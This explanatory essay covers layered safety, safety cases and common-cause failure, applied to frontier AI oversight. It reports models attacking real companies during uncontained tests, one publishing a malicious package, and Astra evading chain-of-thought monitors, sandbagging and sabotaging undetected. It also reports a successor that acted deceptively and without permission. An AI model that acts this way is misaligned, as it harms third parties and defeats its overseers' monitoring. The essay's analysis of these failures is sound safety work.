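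Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not break out. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. It had also switched off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring to measure the models' full ability, and nobody was watching the test logs during the runs.

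Anthropic writes that testing without those safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The mistaken belief that the tests were contained therefore affected several layers, because it justified leaving the safeguards off and also became part of the models' instructions, where it distorted their judgment about whether a target was real.

Three models responded differently to signs that it was real:

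- Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued.
- Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- A newer internal research model realized that its target was real and stopped, though it had already broken into one company's application.

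Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The model's own behavior limited the harm in only one of them, and only after a break-in. In the second, Mythos 5 published a package to a public registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the problem. It occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a tester who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of seeing none of them. Checking every connection before the tests and raising an alarm whenever a supposedly sealed system reached the internet would have been much more effective.

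All three incidents took place in or through Irregular's environment, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own environment. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and UK AISI as separate from that attack. A contractor working for several developers could pass the same configuration mistake to all of them, but Irregular's involvement alone doesn't show that this happened.

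### Shared decisions and the layers that still worked

In all five cases, one assumption or decision weakened more than one layer.

| Case | Shared assumption | Layers it weakened | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Equipment proven on Ariane 4 would suit Ariane 5 | Backup unit, protection in the code, ground tests | Self-destruct system |
| Uber | The operator would catch the software's mistakes | Both automatic brakes | Nothing in time |
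| 737 MAX | Pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds | Use of the second sensor, information for pilots | The crew on the flight before the first crash |
| OpenAI | The sandbox would hold | Classifiers, safety instructions, action review | Some agents' refusals, Hugging Face's detection, a late alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic | The tests had no internet access | Classifiers, monitoring, the models' judgment | One model's decision to stop, the registry's automatic removal |

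*The assumptions are inferences from the investigations. Other causes contributed in every case.*

Many of the failed layers were off or missing before the accident began. Neither of Uber's automatic brakes could respond to Herzberg, and OpenAI's classifiers could not respond to its agents. The formulas for common-cause failure treat a layer as present with some chance of failing. A layer that someone has switched off is certain to fail, so an estimate of joint failure based on its normal performance will be far too low. At Browns Ferry and Fukushima, by contrast, a fire and a flood destroyed equipment that had been working.

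Several of the layers that worked did not depend on the mistaken assumption. The rocket's self-destruct system did not need guidance data, and neither Hugging Face nor the package registry relied on a developer's belief that its tests were sealed. Separate ownership helped in these cases but isn't sufficient. The FAA was separate from Boeing but still depended on it for much of what it knew about MCAS.

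We can't tell from these cases how often shared causes defeat layered systems, because investigators study the cases where protection failed. Successful interventions are less well documented. Few people would have heard about the Lion Air crew that landed safely if the same plane had not crashed the next day.

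## Do two arguments for safety give more confidence than one?

OpenAI and Anthropic each switched off safeguards based on a single argument, that their tests were contained, and both were wrong. A second line of evidence might have exposed the mistake if it hadn't depended on the same belief.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how they could apply to the most advanced AI systems. An argument leg is one self-contained line of evidence and reasoning for a safety claim, and a case may have several. Engineers add legs for the same reason they add safeguards, in case one fails. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues warn that both the evidence and the argument in a safety case are usually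 imperfect.

### Two legs for reactor protection software

The safety case for the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had two arguments, or "legs". Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite it as an example of how engineers had combined arguments for years without a theory of how much this helps. They proposed the beginnings of a theory, first presented in 2003, using a simplified safety case for reactor protection software.

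| | Testing leg | Proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 4,603 demands without a failure | A mathematical check that the code does what its specification requires |
| Main assumption | The test demands represent real use | The specification captures what the plant needs |
| Conclusion if the assumption holds | 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands | The software has no faults |

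More testing reduces the doubt that comes from limited evidence, but it can't reduce doubt about the assumption that the test demands represent real use. If engineers are only 99 percent sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 percent, and even unlimited testing would leave 1 percent. A second argument can help because it relies on a different assumption.

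Suppose each of two testing legs has a 10 percent chance that its assumption is wrong, and its evidence leaves 10 percent doubt even if the assumption is right. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is wrong, so one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent confidence. With two legs, the result depends on r, the chance that both assumptions are wrong:

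confidence = (1 − r) × 0.9.

| Chance that both assumptions are wrong | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (always wrong together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as often as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Confidence never exceeds 90 percent here because the calculation counts two sound legs the same as one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, and the assumptions were independent, confidence would be 97.2 percent.

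Two legs of different kinds give more confidence than two of the same kind. With the same 10 percent figures, the testing leg alone gives 81 percent confidence and the proof leg alone gives 90 percent. Together they give 98.1 percent if their assumptions are independent. If both assumptions are wrong at once 5 percent of the time, confidence falls to 94.5 percent, and the remaining doubt nearly triples, from 1.9 to 5.5 percent.

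Bloomfield and Littlewood think the two legs are unlikely to be independent. Engineers who discover that their tests don't represent real use have misunderstood something about the plant, and the same misunderstanding may have affected the specification. Testing can also refute the proof leg, because a single relevant failure disproves its claim that the software has no faults.

### The cost of a shared assumption

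Suppose two legs each have a 10 percent chance of being invalid, meaning that some assumption is wrong, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. If the legs are independent, the chance that both are invalid is 1 percent.

Now suppose half of each leg's doubt comes from one assumption that both legs share, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Each leg also has its own separate doubt of about 5.26 percent, which keeps its total at 10 percent:

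1 − (0.95 × 0.9474) = 0.10.

Both legs are invalid if the shared assumption is wrong, or if it is right and both separate doubts turn out to be justified:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.053.

| Number of legs | All invalid, if independent | All invalid, if half the doubt is shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.01% |

Doubt about the shared assumption sets a floor of 5 percent, much as βQ does for identical pumps, so adding a third leg would barely lower the figure. Halving that doubt would reduce the figure for two legs to about 2.8 percent. A system can still be safe when every argument for its safety is invalid, but its developer would then have no good reason to believe it is safe.

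### When good news lowers confidence

A second argument for a system's safety can make someone less confident that it is safe, even if the new evidence is entirely favorable. Littlewood and Wright (2007) found this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* by modeling how an expert should update their beliefs about software after both legs of an argument, testing and proof, succeed. A second safeguard, by contrast, never makes a system less safe if it can only block harm and doesn't interfere with the first.

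The model includes the specification and the oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether the program responded correctly. Either may be wrong, and an error in one makes an error in the other more likely. In one example, the expert's confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 changes as follows.

| | Without a proof | With a successful proof |
|---|---|---|
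| Without tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| After 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

Each leg raises confidence on its own, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it from 99.96 to 96.7 percent. A simplified version with round numbers shows why:

1. Imagine 10,000 programs that have passed all their tests. In 9,996 cases the specification is right and the program is safe. In the other 4, the specification and the oracle contain the same error, so the tests missed the fact that the program is unsafe. Confidence in a program picked at random is 99.96 percent.
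2. Engineers now try to prove that each program matches its specification. If the specification is right, the proof succeeds only for a flawless program. Most safe programs have some rare fault that keeps them within the permitted failure rate but defeats the proof. If one safe program in 100 is flawless, about 100 pass.
3. If the specification is wrong, the model pessimistically assumes that the proof always succeeds. All 4 unsafe programs pass.
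4. Of the 104 programs that pass both legs, 4 are unsafe. Confidence has fallen to about 96.2 percent.

Favorable evidence raises confidence in a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The proof ruled out 99 percent of the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones, so it lowered confidence in safety. Littlewood and Wright emphasize that the successful tests cast doubt on the oracle and so weaken the proof leg. In their figures, however, the proof has a larger effect, because it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 percent.

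The same reasoning can apply to a single leg. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 percent, because such a long clean run made it much more likely that the test oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce these results, and they concede that some of the beliefs seem unrealistic. In the two-leg example, the expert starts almost certain that the specification is right. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They found no example of the reverse case, in which adding clean tests to a successful proof lowers confidence.

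A second argument often increases confidence. In a more ordinary example, each argument alone left 12 percent doubt, and the two together left 4.5 percent, but multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 percent.

Shared errors matter much more than the unusual cases. In a version of the model with a perfectly reliable proof method, the expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle would be right in all those cases, the doubt left after both legs succeed is 0.02 percent. If the oracle would be wrong in all of them, the remaining doubt is 9.8 percent.

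### What AI developers argue

An AI developer can offer three main arguments for safety: the model can't do the harm, safeguards would stop it, and the model behaves well in tests. The first argument relies heavily on testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the company policies it compared include evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI can no longer use the first argument for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity because it has rated the model's ability there "Critical", so its case must rest on the other two.

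All three legs can depend on the same assumptions.

| Shared assumption | The model can't do the harm | Safeguards would stop it | The model behaves well in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests bring out the model's full ability | It may be able to do more than it showed | It may later defeat a sandbox that held during testing | It may have lacked the skill to misbehave successfully |
| The model acts the same when it notices a test | It may have underperformed deliberately | It may not have tried to get past the safeguards | It may misbehave only outside tests |
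| The company's staff and models grade results correctly | They may miss partial success | They may miss a quiet escape | They may accept a dishonest answer |

Rising capability can weaken all the legs at once. A more capable model is more likely to be able to cause the harm and to find a way around the safeguards, and it may also be better at recognizing a test.

### Models that notice they are being tested

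Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It doesn't prove that the model would behave differently elsewhere, but it weakens the evidence from tests. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well whenever it does. If testers run 1,000 tests and see no misbehavior, only about 100 of them provide evidence about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is then about 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. This bound assumes that the 100 unrecognized tests resemble real use.

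A model can also mistake a real environment for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package, so its judgment about whether it is being tested can affect real systems as well as test scores.

Evaluation awareness undermines good results much more than bad ones. If a model misbehaves in a test, its developer has a reason to worry whether or not the model noticed the test. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI canceled the model's release. If the model had scored better, the reason might have been better behavior or a better ability to recognize the tests.

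### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only this stage of a model's training, not its use inside the company or its release.

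Several of the recommendations bear directly on the shared assumptions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning from monitors;
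- store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them;
- use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and fix the gaps they find.

The first recommendation works only as well as developers can detect that a model has noticed a test. If they look for signs in the model's written reasoning, the threshold depends on that reasoning being complete and honest, and so does much of their monitoring.

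OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The veto helps if even one manager is worried, but they all work for the same company and read the same document, so they may all miss a hidden flaw in its evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists who were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, even though rival teams around the world checked one another's work.

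Another recommendation is to make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. That would help a developer find out which argument legs an unreliable grader had affected.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains broader access. A safety case that was convincing during training would therefore need different evidence at release.

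### Four claims for Apollo to test

Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
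3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second and third of these four claims depend on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean test record and a clean history of internal use would be much less reassuring. Testing or internal use might still reveal a harmful action, but a model that concealed its plans could also wait for a better opportunity. The first claim is the most independent, because Apollo can examine training data and rewards without relying on what the finished model reveals.

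Outside assessors also reduce dependence on one company's graders, but they still depend partly on OpenAI. They will use its data and monitoring systems, and Apollo can report what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Is one strong argument better?

One strong leg that others can easily check may be worth more than several weak legs that share their doubts. A single leg with a 2 percent chance of being invalid is better than the pair in the worked example, which fails 5.3 percent of the time, and better than three of the weaker legs. The pair does better only if its legs share less than about an eighth of their doubt. A short argument also makes it easier to find the assumption that matters most.

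Strong legs take a lot of work to build and are sometimes unavailable. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a Paris railway system with about 20,000 lines of code whose safety assessment took 100 person-years. For a large AI model, nobody has a comparable way to prove that it will behave well. The choice is often between one weak leg and several, and in that case a second leg with different assumptions is worth having.

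Developers can still make some legs simple. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a British rule for air traffic software that allows a complex first leg but calls for a deliberately simple second one. For AI, the simple leg might be that a training system has no route to the internet. OpenAI now considers this isolation the responsible way to train frontier models, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. That test depends on the models making a real effort, so it again relies on the assumption that they show their full ability. An engineer who checks for a network connection doesn't need that assumption.

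This leg of the argument is available mainly during research. Once people use an agent for practical work, it may need internet access and permission to act, so the developer has to depend more on alignment and monitoring, for which the evidence is harder to check.

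## Can extra layers create false confidence?

Most of the harm from a weak safety case comes from decisions people base on it. A developer that trusts its stack of safeguards may release a more capable model, give an agent wider access or monitor it less closely.

Extra layers can provide less safety than expected for three reasons. People may take more risk because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. Each person guarding against a harm may do less because others are also guarding against it, which is called shirking. And decision makers may overrate a stack of safeguards by multiplying the layers' failure rates as if the failures were independent. Better measurement can correct this last problem. Risk compensation can be a sensible choice, as when a driver with better brakes knowingly goes a little faster.

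### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

In the mid to late 1960s the U.S. government required several car safety features, including seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. The economist Sam Peltzman found no fall in deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his 1975 conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman's explanation was that drivers have a "demand for risk" and drive less carefully when crashes become less dangerous to them, so fewer occupants die but more people outside the car do.

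Drivers would have to change their behavior a lot to cancel the benefit to themselves. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research center, gives the example of an airbag that cuts the risk of injury in an accident by 25 percent. If drivers with airbags had 10 percent more accidents, their overall risk of injury would be 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825 of what it was, a reduction of 17.5 percent instead of 25. They would need a third more accidents to lose the whole benefit. But pedestrians get no protection from the airbag, so any increase in accidents is a loss for them.

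Other researchers mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. By contrast, *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) concluded that the effect was large enough to matter, though its estimates were imprecise.

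Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found some compensation but used totals for whole populations. Such totals can't show whether the drivers who had the safety devices were the ones who drove differently, and many other things affect road deaths from year to year.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and later studied how the drivers accelerated and what they thought about the brakes. They identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the added safety, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. Identifying these behaviors doesn't show how much they reduced the brakes' benefit.

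Disappointing accident figures can have other causes. TRL, a British transport research organization, found that antilock brakes were associated with more accidents among women and older men. It suggested that many drivers could not benefit from the brakes as built, even when they understood them. A device can also move risk to someone else. A car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver behind. In crash data from five U.S. states, antilock brakes reduced a car's risk of hitting the vehicle ahead on wet roads by about 32 percent but raised its risk of being struck from behind by about 30 percent, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error.

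The evidence therefore suggests that drivers sometimes offset part of a safety device's benefit by taking more risk, but not that safety devices usually achieve nothing. The evidence also concerns only drivers, who feel the speed of the car and risk their own lives. An AI company's managers have different incentives, and other people may bear much of the harm if the company's safeguards fail.

### Sagan's case against more guards

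After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at U.S. nuclear facilities. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure, and he gave three reasons. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his argument.

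An added component can fail in a way that destroys the others, which is called common-mode error. Sagan's example is a plane that can fly on one engine, but where 40 percent of engine failures, such as fires, also take out all the other engines. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a plane with one engine loses all power on 1,000 flights in a million, a plane with two on about 800, and a plane with three on about 1,200. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

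In the beta-factor model, an extra component at worst leaves reliability unchanged, but here each extra engine adds its own chance of destroying the plane. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because a larger force is more likely to include someone who secretly works for the attackers.

Guards, unlike redundant pumps, know about each other, so each may shirk and rely on the others. Sagan modeled a guard who is 75 percent effective alone, with each additional guard lowering every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In this model, six guards provide no protection.

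*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much this result depends on the assumption. It replaced the subtraction with a proportional loss, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent of its current value.

| Guards | Lose 15 points each time (Sagan) | Lose 15 percent each time | Lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
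| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

*Chance of stopping an attack if any one guard can do so, calculated from Bunn's description of the models.*

All three columns assume that the guards succeed or fail independently, so even the milder models may be too optimistic. Bunn argues that a proportional loss is more plausible because many facilities rely on large guard forces, though the people who run them could all be mistaken.

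Bunn also gives reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay. It could also assign two people to every critical task, so that no single traitor could cause a catastrophe. But interviews suggested that plants which increased security after 2001 had overworked their guards and lowered their hiring and training standards. Bunn knew of no public data on the strength of any of these effects.

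*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but not that real guards behave as assumed.

**Overcompensation** is Sagan's name for risk compensation, and his main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed a joint in the booster rocket. On the cold night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

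The managers' testimony supports the claim that the second ring reassured them. But Challenger is one case, and others have explained it differently. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed the organization's rules, which had gradually made serious risks seem acceptable. Sagan's reading also fits overrating the backup at least as well as risk compensation, because the managers acted as if the cold could disable only one ring.

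### What happens when the checker relaxes?

People who check the same thing may each leave the work to the other. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how two U.S. fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The second pilot was supposed to independently confirm the first pilot's identification, but he couldn't see clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. This is an anecdote, so it shows that double checking can fail this way but not how often.

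Reviewers may rely on machines in the same way. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that even experts stop checking a nearly perfect machine. That research is better evidence than the helicopter case.

A new layer can still help even if a reviewer is careless. Suppose a person reviewing an agent's actions misses 40 percent of the harmful ones, and the developer adds an automatic monitor.

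| | Monitor misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | – | 40% | 40% |
| Strong monitor, reviewer stays careful | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Strong monitor, reviewer relaxes | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Weak monitor, reviewer relaxes | 50% | 90% | 45% |

*Assuming that the monitor and the reviewer miss actions independently.*

With the strong monitor, the reviewer's relaxation doubles the number of missed actions, but the system still misses a fifth as many as the reviewer did alone. With the weak monitor, the system misses more than the reviewer did alone. The pair can't miss more than the monitor misses by itself, so a monitor that is better than the original reviewer always helps, even if the reviewer stops looking. This is true whether or not their mistakes are independent.

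False reassurance is therefore most dangerous when a layer is weak but looks strong. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, two of the seven safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts. If a reviewer became less careful because either safeguard was in place, the system would be less safe than it would be without that safeguard.

There is weaker evidence that users trust an answer more because a filter let it through. In the study of people who wrote code with an AI assistant, participants overrated the security of their code. That finding concerns trust in an assistant rather than in a filter, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

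### Releasing a more dangerous model because it has safeguards

OpenAI relied on layers of safeguards to release a more dangerous capability in GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, 2026, it announced that, despite Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The company's leaders used an internal report on those safeguards in making the decision. OpenAI published a summary of the report, leaving out details that might help attackers.

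Some of the published evidence is encouraging. On OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the system card says that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts was meant to defeat earlier models, which makes a newer model look better by comparison. The tests also exclude the model's production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of the stack.

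One of the added layers has become harder to rely on. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to every use of Astra with tools outside the company. But the monitors read the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. Still, assuming that this monitoring is as strong as before would overstate how much protection the layers provide together.

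OpenAI also took several steps inconsistent with blind faith in layers. It delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. On September 9 it added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It later canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behavior, although it could have argued that monitoring would contain that behavior.

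The company relied on its safeguards when it decided to release Astra, but that doesn't mean it overrated them. Finding out whether it did would require comparing the protection it expected with the misuse that gets through.

The 2026 test incidents are stronger evidence of false confidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic left safeguards off, believing their tests were sealed. Complacency only partly explains this, since the tests required some of those safeguards to be off. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

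### When more use is still safer

A layer that leads to more use can still reduce total harm. Suppose a system receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month and its only layer misses one in ten, so it gives 100 harmful answers. The developer adds an equally good second layer and expects both to miss one request in 100, but their failures have a correlation of 0.3, so both miss 3.7 in 100. If the developer then opens the system to more users and the miss rate stays the same, the system will still give fewer harmful answers than before as long as it receives fewer than about 2,700 dangerous requests a month.

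| Dangerous requests per month | Harmful answers expected | Actual harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 74 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 185 |

The extra layer reduces total harm as long as dangerous requests increase by a factor of less than 2.7. The developer, who assumes the layers fail independently, thinks the threshold is 10. If dangerous requests increase fivefold, the developer expects harm to halve, but it almost doubles.

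More use also has benefits, which a count of harms leaves out. Drivers who go faster arrive sooner, and a model like Astra can help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. Whether these benefits justify the remaining risk depends partly on who bears that risk. Chirinko and Harper studied American highway policy when lawmakers were requiring seat belts and airbags and relaxing speed limits, and expected only a modest net reduction in deaths. A company that adds safeguards while releasing a more capable model is making a similar trade.

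### Keeping confidence in line with the evidence

The simplest precaution is to count a layer as protection only after testing it in the form that will be deployed. Developers can then widen access in steps, measuring what gets through all the layers together before each increase.

Bunn objects to describing guards as "effective" without saying against whom. Guards who reliably stop three attackers may be useless against ten. Nuclear regulators therefore define a design basis threat, which sets the number and abilities of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. An AI developer could likewise claim that its stack withstands, for example, a skilled team working for a month with automated tools. Managers would find it much harder to overestimate a stack described this way than one described as having "several layers of protection."

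American nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks, using equipment similar to laser tag. Bunn wants people outside the guard force to design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to look seriously for their own shirking. He also notes that guards know when an exercise is happening, so the exercise probably won't reveal shirking. Unannounced test cases avoid this problem for both automatic monitors and human reviewers. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may have stopped detecting misbehavior.

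Near misses deserve the same attention as failures. Suppose a classifier blocks 40 dangerous answers in a month that the model should have refused to write. The team will feel safer if it records these as successes for the stack. If it records them as failures of refusal training, it will notice if the number rises to 80 the next month, with only the classifier keeping those answers from users. Near-miss reports also have to reach someone who can act on them, and they have to be complete, unlike the Lion Air crew's report on their faulty 737 MAX.

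## Which layers of protection lie outside the AI developer?

Someone who gets a harmful answer from an AI model may still need materials, skill and a target they can reach before they can harm anyone. People outside the AI company can stop them along the way.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps by which an AI capability leads to damage. A developer creates the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most of the safeguards in earlier sections act on the first two steps. The paper calls measures at the later steps adaptation and divides them into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward.

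They compare this to climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. In their view, work on the risks of advanced AI had focused too much on the models. They list possible measures without judging how well each would work.

### One attempt, from access to harm

The table follows two people who want an AI model's help, one to make a dangerous pathogen and the other to attack a computer network.

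| Step | Pathogen | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The AI company checks identity and limits features | The same |
| Asking for help | The AI company closes the account and warns other companies or the police | The same |
| Preparing (avoidance) | DNA suppliers refuse the order; police investigate | Police investigate; the threat of prosecution may deter |
| Carrying it out (defense) | Vaccines and protective equipment prevent infections | Software makers and network owners repair flaws; staff cut off the intruder |
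| After the first harm (remedy) | Doctors recognize the disease; health agencies contain it | Engineers restore systems from backups; insurers compensate victims |

Closing an account does little if its owner can open another with a different company, so this safeguard depends on companies sharing warnings. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity funder they work for, wants to develop ways to report signs of misuse to the police. They consider this an increasingly important complement to refusals and access limits.

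Police can act only on threats they recognize. U.S. border officers may confiscate a suspicious sample, but they have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The threat of punishment also depends on finding the culprit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found the United States still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack.

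Liability and insurance pay for harm after it happens, but they can also help prevent it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that penalties matter mainly because people expect them. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that doesn't repair known flaws. In November 2026 a White House AI task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America.

AI models' mistakes are also a barrier to misuse, though nobody designed them as a safeguard. SecureBio and RAND analyzed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study of novices working with AI models and found that the models often gave them incorrect advice. Better models will remove that barrier, so a low rate of successful misuse today may partly reflect weak models and be poor evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

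### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA from companies that build it to a specified sequence, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. When a supplier screens an order, it compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If something looks dangerous, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In 2026, the head of one DNA supplier still described screening as largely an honor system (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

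On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
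- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

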